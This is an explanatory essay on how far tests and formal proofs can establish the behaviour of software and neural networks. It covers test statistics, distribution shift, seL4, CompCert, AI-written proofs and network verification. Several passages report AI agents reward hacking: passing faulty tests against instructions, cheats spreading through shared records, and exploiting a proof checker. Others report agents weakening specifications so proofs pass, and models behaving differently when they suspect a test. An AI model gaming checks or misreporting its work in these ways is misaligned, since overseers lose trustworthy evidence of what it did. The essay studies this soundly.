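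How much this matters depends on who supplies the inputs. If a network sorts a factory's own photographs, a random sample still gives a valid average error rate, because pictures altered in this way almost never arise by chance. If someone gains from a wrong answer and can search for one, the average is a poor guide to how often they will succeed. Developers have learned to block the simplest attacks, but the National Academies report that more sophisticated ones keep appearing. For small networks and small changes, mathematical proofs can sometimes rule out attacks altogether.

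### Equal scores from different systems

Two systems with the same test score may have learned different things. In the spring example from the first section, two formulas likewise fitted both measurements but gave different results for the load in between.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues, mostly at Google, call training underspecified when many different solutions do equally well on the data and the test. One of their examples is the standard model of an epidemic, in which each infected person passes the disease on at a rate *β* and recovers at a rate *γ*. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of cases grows in proportion to exp((*β* − *γ*)*t*), so early case counts reveal only the difference between the two rates.

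Suppose that difference, *β* − *γ*, is 0.2 a day. Rates of 0.3 and 0.1 fit the early data, and so do 0.6 and 0.4. In the model, the share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln *R*)/*R*, where *R* is *β*/*γ*. The first pair of rates gives an *R* of 3 and a peak of 30% of the population, while the second gives an *R* of 1.5 and a peak of about 6%. No amount of early data would show which forecast is right, because both pairs fit it equally well.

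The researchers then trained sets of neural networks with the same program and data, changing only the random numbers the program uses to start training. Networks within a set scored almost equally on ordinary test images but differed much more on "stress tests", such as blurred or pixelated pictures, or photographs of the eye from a type of camera absent from the training data. A developer who saw only the ordinary scores would have had no reason to prefer one network to another.

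In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. On the usual test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where neither sentence implies the other, some copies got every case wrong, and the best got 66% right. Many had apparently learned to look for shared words, a shortcut that works on most ordinary examples.

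Porter and colleagues note that when engineers vary an aircraft's speed in a test, they already know that speed affects how it flies. With a learned system, engineers can vary the factor that should matter and see correct decisions, even though the system is responding to something else that happened to vary with it.

Keller Jordan later studied repeated training runs on two standard image collections (*Calibrated Chaos*, 2023) and found that most of the variation in test scores came from the limited number of test images. On further images of the same kind, the networks would have been about equally accurate. Equal scores can therefore justify the claim that two systems have similar average accuracy on inputs like those in the test, but not that they will behave alike on other inputs.

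### Conditions in the test and conditions in use

Some differences between testing and use are easy to correct for. Suppose a vision system errs in 0.1% of daytime images and 2% of night-time ones. If a tenth of the test images show night scenes, the overall error rate in testing is 0.29%. If the daytime and night-time rates stay the same, a customer who uses the system equally by day and by night can calculate an expected error rate of 1.05% without running any new tests.

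Learned systems that pass tests in one setting often perform worse in another. In 2018, John Zech, Marcus Badgeley and colleagues studied networks that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*). They scored each network by the probability that it would rate a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health scored 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

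The researchers also found a likely reason. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health, and a network could identify an image's institution almost every time. Rating every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every patient from the other institution would have been enough to score 0.861. Much of the apparent skill at detecting pneumonia could therefore have come from recognising the hospital, which didn't help in Indiana. A larger test at the original two institutions would have confirmed the high score more precisely without exposing this problem.

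The National Academies say that a learned system should be trusted only on inputs that its training data covers, but that these inputs are hard to identify. Any two images differ in so many pixels that a pixel-by-pixel comparison puts every new image far from all the training images. Many developers also use data collected for another purpose, so nobody specified which conditions it should include. The range of intended conditions is even harder to describe for the large models behind chatbots, which learn from huge and varied collections of data.

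Present methods also do not reliably recognise unfamiliar inputs. The committee wants safety-critical systems to detect novelty, respond cautiously, and record the new case for later training. A car, for example, might slow down and leave more space around an object it cannot identify. Training on the new case helps the system handle similar ones, but it also changes the system, so the earlier test results no longer apply exactly to the version in use.

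### Systems that change after the test

Butler and Finelli's calculations in the previous section assumed a constant failure rate, and they noted that a rate that changes over time would require still more testing. The simplest cause of such a change is a software update. If an online service handles a million requests a week and its developer replaces the model every week, each version handles at most a million requests. By the 3/*n* rule, even a perfect record could not put the upper limit on the current version's failure rate below three in a million, however many years the service had run. To count the older records, the developer would need reason to think that the updates did not change the relevant behaviour. Regulators have begun to write rules about which changes a maker may introduce without a new approval.

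A system's behaviour can also change while its program and weights stay the same. Many AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, keep notes and consult them later. Sifakis proposes a design for autonomous agents centred on a long-term memory that keeps growing. Testers who start each trial with an empty memory don't see how the agent behaves after its memory has grown.

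When agents work together, each one also responds to what the others have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how much difference this can make. Reward hacking means earning a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in the marking. Every agent received a programming problem with one incorrect automatic test, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code merely to satisfy that test and to report a problem they could not solve as specified.

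Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule in 7% of cases when working alone. Vaid then put them in teams that could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The weights and the rule were the same throughout, so the difference came from what the agents read. Further experiments changed one feature at a time. With an empty record, cheating rose from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68 when a single sentence explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was included stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record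 still cheated. Vaid considers two explanations, which may both be right: agents treat the label as permission, and the code itself shows them a method that works.

The results also varied between models in a way that tests without a teammate's cheat would not have predicted.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |
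| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |

Someone using the middle column to choose between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Terra would have picked the one that cheated more once a cheat was in view. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat at all and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so AI agents do not necessarily show this effect.

Vaid planted one agent that always cheated in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. When the work carried no acceptance labels, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Formulas that assume agents fail independently would therefore be misleading here.

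Cheating spread less when the honest agents in the networks posted warnings, with a rate of 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. In a separate experiment, seeing an accepted cheat also affected the next task in the same conversation, where 70% of the exposed agents cheated, against 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap was smaller, 39% against 32%. Most of the experiments used a single model and began with a planted cheat, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The experiments show that a group can behave very differently from its members, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

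Two reports suggest that unwanted behaviour does spread between agents without being planted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs, in which one agent found a flaw in the program that checked them. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. Within hours the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread between agents through a message board. The foundation cautions that the strength of the effect is unclear. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that read it may have been the most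 easily persuaded.

### Systems that can recognise a test

Some products behave differently when they are being tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the standard emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they did not predict emissions on the road.

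Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour into the software. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because it is trained on a vast amount of text and test scenarios often look artificial. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Suppose a model considers that it might be under test in 96% of the cases in a safety test.

The 96% figure would not show that suspicion made the model behave better. A careful driver who notices a speed camera may have been keeping to the limit anyway. Nor would it show that the model could tell tests from real work, because that also depends on how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use. If it were suspicious in 80% of ordinary tasks, suspicion would be only 1.2 times as common in tests and would be a poor guide to whether a task was a test. If the rate in ordinary tasks were 2%, suspicion would be 48 times as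 common in tests.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can limit what we can conclude from a clean set of results. Suppose a model never misbehaves in 1,000 tests but suspects a test in 960 of them. If suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour, all 1,000 tests count, and the 3/*n* rule puts the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour at 0.3%. If suspicion might make a difference, only the other 40 tests are evidence of how the model acts when it believes the task is real, and the limit for those situations rises to 7.5%. Even that limit may be too low, because the 40 tests may be unusual and a model that expresses no suspicion may still have recognised the test.

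Tests can understate or overstate the risk. A model might behave more carefully than usual if it treats a scenario as an exercise that someone will judge, or less carefully if it treats it as one that can do no real harm. The naive safety case in the first section, which turned a thousand clean tests into odds of 1 in 20,000, did not account for either possibility.

More realistic tests would help, as would comparing a model's behaviour in tests with records of its behaviour in use. According to the UK AI Security Institute's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), monitoring during use is also essential because developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended. Often, one AI model reviews another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. But the institute's tests of models before release indicate that several properties that make this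 monitoring possible are weakening.

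## Proving how ordinary software behaves

An engineer can often work out what an ordinary program will do on an input nobody has tried, because a programming language has a semantics, a precise account of what each instruction does to the computer's memory. The instruction `x = x + 1`, for example, adds one to *x* and changes nothing else. The semantics, the program's text and the inputs together determine every later step. They form a theory of behaviour in the sense of the first section, and a single run that departed from its predictions would refute it.

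The predictions fail where the semantics has gaps. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) counts 191 kinds of action whose result the 1999 C standard leaves undefined. One is adding 1 to the largest number a signed integer variable can hold. Once a program does this, the standard places no limits on what the program does next.

### A counter that stays between 0 and 10

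Consider a program with one whole-number variable, *c*, which starts at 0. When the input is "up", the program adds 1 to *c* if *c* is below 10, and otherwise does nothing. When the input is "down", it subtracts 1 if *c* is above 0, and otherwise does nothing. The claim is that *c* always stays between 0 and 10.

If each input can take two values, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, different sequences of 50 inputs. A tester running a million sequences a second would need about 36 years to try them all, and longer sequences would remain untested.

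The proof has two steps. First, the claim holds at the start, because *c* is 0. Second, suppose the claim holds just before some input. An "up" changes *c* only if *c* is at most 9, so the new value is at most 10. A "down" changes *c* only if *c* is at least 1, so the new value is at least 0. The claim therefore still holds after that input, and so it holds after any number of inputs. This form of argument is called induction, and a condition that holds at the start and still holds after every step is called an invariant.

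The hard part is often finding an invariant that every step preserves. Suppose a second program also starts *c* at 0 but changes it by 2 at a time. It can never reach 7, but "*c* is not 7" fails the second step of the proof. The claim allows *c* to be 5, even though the program never reaches 5, and an "up" would turn 5 into 7. The engineer has to prove the stronger claim that *c* is always even, which implies that it is never 7.

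For a program this small, a model checker can check the claim without anyone finding an invariant. This tool explores every state a model can reach. The original counter has 11 states with two possible inputs in each, so the tool examines 22 steps instead of 10¹⁵ sequences. If it finds a state that breaks the claim, it reports the inputs that led there. It can also check claims about the order of events, such as that every request eventually gets an answer. But the number of states multiplies with each added part, so ten such counters together have about 26 billion. Heiser (2021), in *Verification and seL4*, contrasts this automatic method with theorem proving, which can handle infinitely many states but takes far more labour.

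### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. seL4 is a small kernel developed in Australia, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what they believed was the first proof that the C code of a complete, general-purpose kernel always follows its specification.

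The researchers described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification defines what each request should achieve, an executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code adds the details needed for speed. They proved that the C code does only what the executable specification allows, and that the executable specification allows only what the abstract one allows. Many properties proved about the short abstract version therefore also hold for the C code.

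Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified all 200,000 lines of the proof. The proof took about 20 person-years, including developing new tools and methods, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Much of the work went into more than 150 invariants. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type.

If its assumptions hold, the proof rules out crashes, endless loops and malformed requests that take control of the kernel. It also uncovered 144 defects in the C code, beyond the 16 already found through student projects and work on a version for another processor. This comparison somewhat overstates the proof's advantage, because the earlier work was not a systematic search for defects. Still, many of the 144 were simple mistakes that could crash the kernel or open a security hole. In one, the hardware signalled "no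 interrupt" with the value 255, but the code checked for 0.

Changes to the kernel took a lot of work. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code, but it broke invariants that other parts of the proof relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

### Random tests of a proved compiler

Klein and colleagues had to assume that the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, was correct. Yang and colleagues tested that assumption for a range of compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

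Researchers testing compilers reported more than 325 faults over three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. These compilers included CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), that proof took about three person-years and 42,000 lines.

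The faults in CompCert's translations lay outside the proved stages or in the assumptions behind them. Six were in the unproved front end, which reads the source text and works out the types of numbers. Two came from the mathematical model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on one field of an instruction, so CompCert produced numbers too large for the field and the next tool in the chain rejected them.

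The researchers found no faults in the stages of CompCert that optimise code, although all the other compilers had faults there. The search took about six years of processor time. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which they could not find a wrong translation. The proof had predicted this result, and any of the random programs could have shown the prediction to be wrong.

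CompCert's theorem covers only the translations that the compiler completes, so even the proved stages could still fail to complete one. A commenter on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, who had worked on CompCert, described later Csmith tests in which it stopped with an internal error.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a similar result from a 2026 test. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a data-compression program, and proved its core correct. Another agent then attacked the code, with the proofs removed, using 105 million automatically generated runs. It found no memory errors in the program itself, but it found one in the runtime, the supporting software that every program in the Lean language relies on. It also crashed lean-zip's unproved archive reader with a 156-byte file labelled as containing an enormous amount of data. The clean result for the core is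 weaker evidence for its proofs than it looks, because Lean prevents most memory errors even in unproved code.

### Proofs written by AI agents

For decades, few developers had the resources for proofs on the scale of seL4's. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to bring such proofs into mainstream software engineering, and they have since come to need much less human effort. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, with only occasional directions from a researcher. It has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody has to read all of it to trust the result, because the Lean proof checker verified every step.

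In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, which appeared the same month, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude agents to verify xv6, a Unix-like teaching operating system with a kernel of 6,657 lines. The work took 102 days, including developing the method, and produced 1.6 million lines of proof, about 240 per line of the kernel.

Their proof covers much that the original seL4 proof assumed or avoided. It applies to the compiled machine code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. It also covers the start-up code, several processors running at once, and power failures at any moment. One result is that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can output only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors.

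The work exposed 11 faults in xv6. For instance, the kernel did not clear the processor's store of recent instructions before starting a program, so the processor could have run instructions left over from an earlier program. Changing the code has also become easier. Each time the researchers altered the kernel, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours.

The theorem does not guarantee that the system will ever respond, since a machine that printed nothing would also satisfy it. The researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it produces output. They have not proved that one program cannot observe another's data.

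Companies are applying these methods to software in use. Slides from Lean (2026) describe work at Google on low-level code written in Rust, and quote a developer of Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Agents can also write many of the intermediate conditions that a proof needs. In *SpecAgent* (2026), they wrote enough of these to prove 604 of 811 target properties, some in real projects. The targets in those projects were the absence of run-time errors, a much weaker claim than full correctness.

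### The model and the machine

A proof applies to a real computer only as far as the computer matches the model. *What the Proofs Assume*, from the seL4 project, lists the project's current assumptions. For some types of processor, the compiler is no longer among them, because an automatic tool checks the compiled code. The proofs still assume that the assembly code, start-up code and hardware are correct, and that devices that write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel. A separate proof that secrets do not leak leaves out timing, so a program might still infer secret information from how long an operation takes. The page advises readers to worry more about these assumptions than about mistakes in the proof.

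Engineers can test the model even when they cannot prove it right. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran short instruction sequences on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and then proved that their model allowed each result they saw. Their main proof also exposed a fault in the official mathematical model of the RISC-V processor.

Testing xv6 only on the emulator had hidden another fault. The emulator starts in a mode where the hardware records which pages of memory a program has used. Under the RISC-V specification, processors start in a mode where the kernel must record this. xv6 neither recorded page use nor switched modes, so it would have failed on a processor that followed the specification. The researchers found the fault because their proof used the specification's starting mode.

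### What Rice's theorem rules out

Automatic checking also has a mathematical limit. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No checker can always tell whether a program ever prints the word "fire". If one could, it would also let us tell whether any program P ever finishes. We would switch off P's printing and add an instruction at the end that prints "fire", so the new program would print the word exactly when P finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it finishes.

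But engineers need a proof only for the program they intend to use, and they can design that program to make the proof easier. The designers of the seL4 kernel kept device drivers outside it, ran it on one processor and disabled interrupts most of the time. They also wrote the prototype in a restricted form of the language Haskell and proved that every function finishes. An automatic checker can also return "don't know", and the engineer can then simplify the code or write a proof by hand.

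The xv6 result suggests that engineers may not need to restrict themselves so much. The designers of xv6 did not write it for verification, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich made only minor changes besides fixing the faults. The choice is harder with a trained neural network, because training sets the details of the program.

### Whether the specification says what people meant

Klein and colleagues acknowledged that a specification can fail to describe what users expect, so a cynic could object that their proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. However, people can check their specification more easily than the C code because it is a third as long and uses simpler concepts.

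Fermat's Last Theorem is an unusually easy case. Its statement fits on one line, and a program confirmed that the agents had proved the same statement as in Lean's standard mathematical library. Most software has no agreed statement to compare with. One of the main theorems about lean-zip is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, but this would also be true of a program that left every file unchanged.

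*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the possible errors with a small task. Given a sorted list and a number, a program must return the number's first position, counting from zero, or −1 if the number is absent. The last column below follows from what each specification requires.

| Fault in the specification | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids repeated numbers in the list | Excludes 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | A program that mishandles repeats can pass |
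| Does not require a sorted list | Allows 3, 2, 3 | A correct binary search fails, because it needs sorted input |
| Does not allow the answer −1 | Rejects −1 when 24 is absent | Every program fails |
| Allows any matching position | Accepts position 3 for 20, which first occurs at position 1 | A program that returns the wrong position can pass |

The researchers then had AI models write specifications for 581 harder tasks from programming competitions, and tested the results. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8% of the tasks, and the other leading models on 51% to 58%. The models often failed on problems that current agents can write correct code for. An AI judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught. Newer models may well do better, but competition problems come with careful descriptions, which most software projects lack.

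Agents that write both the specification and the proof can also make their own task easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents sometimes weakened a function's specification until the proof went through. One agent altered the kernel and added an unproved assumption that hid a fault it had not noticed. Late in the project, the researchers learned that their theorem about crash recovery was empty, because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded this in a long project document that the researchers had not read in full.

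They responded by putting specifications and proofs in separate files and making clear which files agents could change. An automatic check also listed every assumption behind the final theorem. Because that theorem concerns only what appears on the console, people can judge it without reading the thousands of intermediate specifications. If one of those is too weak to support the theorem, the proof fails.

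Other projects had similar problems. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built a proof checker that passed all their own tests but could accept a false proof. Independent review and testing exposed the error. *ProofVMM* (2026) describes an agent that proved 21 correct theorems, none of which resolved the main obstacles to its target result. *Specula* (2026), which uses agents to prepare real system code for model checking, reports that the agents' models often omit important behaviour. The agents also tend to assume textbook invariants for well-known designs, even where the developers deliberately departed from them.

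Participants in the discussion behind *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) concluded that the bottleneck has moved from proving programs correct to producing the right specifications. The xv6 project largely supports this conclusion. Its agents were good at proving a clearly stated property but poor at choosing useful abstractions, and revising specifications was the slowest part of the work. The researchers' instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

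Agents can also help with specifications. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an agent gradually found the right concepts for a problem, and the person supervising it learned the correct specification by reading and questioning what it wrote. That person still had to judge whether the specification was right.

For systems that act in the open world, such as the valet-parking robot in the first section, the difficulty is older than AI-written proofs. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) described the lack of clear requirements as a significant bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems.

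## Proving how a trained neural network behaves

A trained neural network is also a program, and a simple one. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. The most common of these functions, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so relu(3) = 3 and relu(−3) = 0. Anyone who has the weights can calculate the output for a given input, but it is hard to prove something about every input in a range at once.

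Each ReLU unit is either on, passing its total to the next layer, or off, contributing nothing. If engineers knew which units were on, the network would reduce to one linear formula, and finding its highest and lowest values would be routine. But each added unit can double the number of on-off patterns, so a network of 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### Bounding the output of a small network

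For example, a network with one input and two units might compute f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5), where x lies between 0 and 1. Its output is never negative, because it rises from 0 to 0.5 over the first half of the range and then stays at 0.5.

The simplest way to prove such a claim automatically is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest values each part of the network could take.

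| Range of x | relu(x) | relu(x − 0.5) | Resulting range for f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |

The first row does not prove the claim because interval arithmetic ignores that both terms depend on the same x. An output of −0.5 would need x = 0 to make the first term 0 and x = 1 to make the second term 0.5. After the range of x is split at 0.5, neither half allows a negative value, so together they prove the claim.

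More precise tools carry straight-line formulas through the network instead of plain numbers. Between 0 and 1, relu(x − 0.5) never rises above the line 0.5x, so f(x) is at least x − 0.5x = 0.5x. This is never negative, and no split is necessary. For the upper limit, relu(x − 0.5) never falls below the line x − 0.5, so f(x) is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Using zero as the lower line would also be correct, but would prove only that f(x) is at most 1. Good tools therefore search for the lines that give the tightest result.

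In a deep network, each layer loosens the bounds, until they are too loose to prove anything. The tool then uses a procedure called branch and bound. It splits the problem, either by dividing the range of inputs or by treating a unit's on and off cases separately, and calculates new bounds for each part. It drops any part where the bounds prove the claim and keeps splitting the rest, while also searching for an input that breaks the claim. For ReLU networks, this always reaches an answer in principle, because each part is linear once every unit is fixed as on or off, but it may take far too long.

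Loose bounds can leave a true claim unproved, but they cannot prove a false one, provided that the tool itself is correct.

### From collision avoidance to 138 million parameters

The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers built an experimental version from 45 networks of 300 units each. Each network receives five numbers describing an encounter, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a sharp turn. One requirement is that the network not choose "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof of this requirement covers every combination of distances, angles and speeds in the stated ranges.

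In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several such requirements with a tool called Reluplex, which split a unit into its two cases only when necessary. Some proofs took seconds, others days, and some attempts never finished. An annual competition now includes the same problems, with a limit of 116 seconds each.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, held in July. Its main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a claim and a time limit. This is a selection of the networks.

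| Task of the network | Parameters | Claim to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice meets safety requirements across a range of encounters |
| Predicting power-grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predictions break physical limits by no more than a set tolerance |
| Estimating the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate stays in an expected range, or moves in the right direction, when sensor readings change |
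| Recognising objects in photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one pixel and all of them change slightly |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the problems, or 94%. It proved the claim in 1,982 cases and found an input that violated it in the other 1,182. The tool combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. A deliberately simple entry, which used bounds without splitting, settled 46%.

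The 94% does not apply to networks in general, because participants voted on which sets of problems to include in the main track, and the people who propose problems adjust their difficulty. For some image networks, they removed the cases that a basic tool could already prove. The selection also changes from year to year, so the percentages do not measure progress. The previous main track had 16 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the new one has 24.

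Some verification problems will probably always be hard. For example, a logic puzzle can be rewritten as a small network in which some input produces a particular output only if the puzzle has a solution. A tool that could verify every network quickly could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and computer scientists know of no method that can.

The tools are software and can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 answers from one leading tool, NeuralSAT, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. They recorded none from Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 problems settled. Researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months using the AI coding agent Claude Code. However, the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they can catch a false proof only if someone finds an input that contradicts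 it. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, as the Lean proof checker does for mathematics. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so an input very close to the limit may produce a different result on a real machine.

### What a proof about one photograph covers

Sifakis wrote in 2023 that "the validation of neural networks can therefore only be empirical". He accepted that calculating bounds layer by layer was possible in theory, but considered it impractical for networks with complicated structures. His general claim about validation was already too strong, given the proofs about ACAS Xu, and the 1,982 proofs in the 2026 competition contradict it more clearly.

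It is still a fair description of the large models behind chatbots. The competition's language problems concern classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. A separate language model, which the proof does not cover, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The proof covers a box in the space of such lists, drawn around the paraphrases that the researchers generated, so a paraphrase they did not think of may fall outside the box.

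Even for image networks, testing remains part of the argument. Researchers usually try to prove local robustness, which means that the network's label for one correctly labelled photograph stays the same as long as no colour value changes by more than a small amount. A proof rules out adversarial examples, like the school bus mislabelled as an ostrich, among all versions of that photograph altered within this limit. It does not cover any other photograph, so researchers repeat the proof for thousands of test images and report how often it succeeds.

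Konstantin Kaulen did this for six networks he had trained to make such proofs easier. The results for four of them are below. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. Colour values run from 0 to 255.

| Images and permitted change | Network | Labelled correctly | Labelled correctly, with proof | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
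| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Each proof is mathematical, but the 66% is an estimate from 10,000 test images. For new images of the same kind, the true figure should lie within about one percentage point of it. The estimate does not apply to other kinds of image.

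The table also shows how much accuracy can fall when networks are trained to make their behaviour provable. Networks trained without this aim label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The wide network labels more images correctly than the standard one, but the tool completed fewer proofs about it.

### Controllers in a feedback loop

When a network steers a vehicle, engineers care more about where the vehicle ends up than about any single output. Each command changes the vehicle's position, which changes the network's next input. To cover every possible run, a tool starts with a set of positions, bounds the commands the network could give there, and calculates a set that contains every possible next position. It then repeats the calculation from that set. If none of these reachable sets includes an unsafe position, the vehicle is safe for the number of steps calculated.

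Small errors in the bounds can grow quickly. Suppose a vehicle starts within 1 metre of the centre of its lane, and at each step the controller moves it halfway back to the centre, from position x to x − 0.5x. After ten steps it is within a millimetre of the centre. Interval arithmetic treats the position and the correction as unrelated, so it allows a position of 1 metre together with a correction of half a metre in the wrong direction. The resulting bound is 1.5 metres after one step and nearly 58 metres after ten.

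Tools such as CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, avoid much of this growth by using geometric shapes that preserve the relation between position and command. CORA can be used, for example, to prove that a car keeps a safe distance over a set period.

To prove how a system behaves over an unlimited period, engineers can look for an invariant, as they would for an ordinary program. One set of competition problems includes a network that classes a region of states as safe. The tool has to prove that every state in the region meets the safety limits, and that a system starting from any of them is still in the region at the next step. The proof covers the whole bounded space of possible states, not just those near a few test points. The systems are small, though, with two to six state variables.

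The proof also needs a model of the vehicle. In another set of problems, about a drone, the designers replaced the equations of flight with a small network trained to approximate them. This made the calculation easier, but the proof applies only to the approximation.

### Leaving the camera network out of the proof

Reachable sets are much harder to calculate when the network's input is a camera image, because the calculation requires a mathematical description of every image the camera might produce from every position, in every kind of light. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) consider this infeasible. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, they leave the network out, analyse the rest of the system, and work out what the network would have to do to keep the vehicle safe.

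One example is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A 24-layer network processes a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees from it.

The researchers divided position and heading into three ranges each, giving nine possible estimates, and allowed the network to produce any of them at any time. A program then worked backwards from the unsafe states to find every estimate that could lead to one. The remaining estimates form the weakest assumption, which is the least demanding requirement on the network that still guarantees safety.

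Suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the line and has turned more than about 12 degrees to the right. Three of the nine estimates are safe because they make the controller turn left. One of these is correct, and the other two are wrong about either the position or the heading. The network can therefore make some errors, as long as none leads to a dangerous command. This gives its developers a more precise target for testing than overall accuracy.

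The method also worked with finer divisions. With 303 possible estimates, the model of the controller and aircraft had 92,709 states, but the requirement on the network had only 301. The calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

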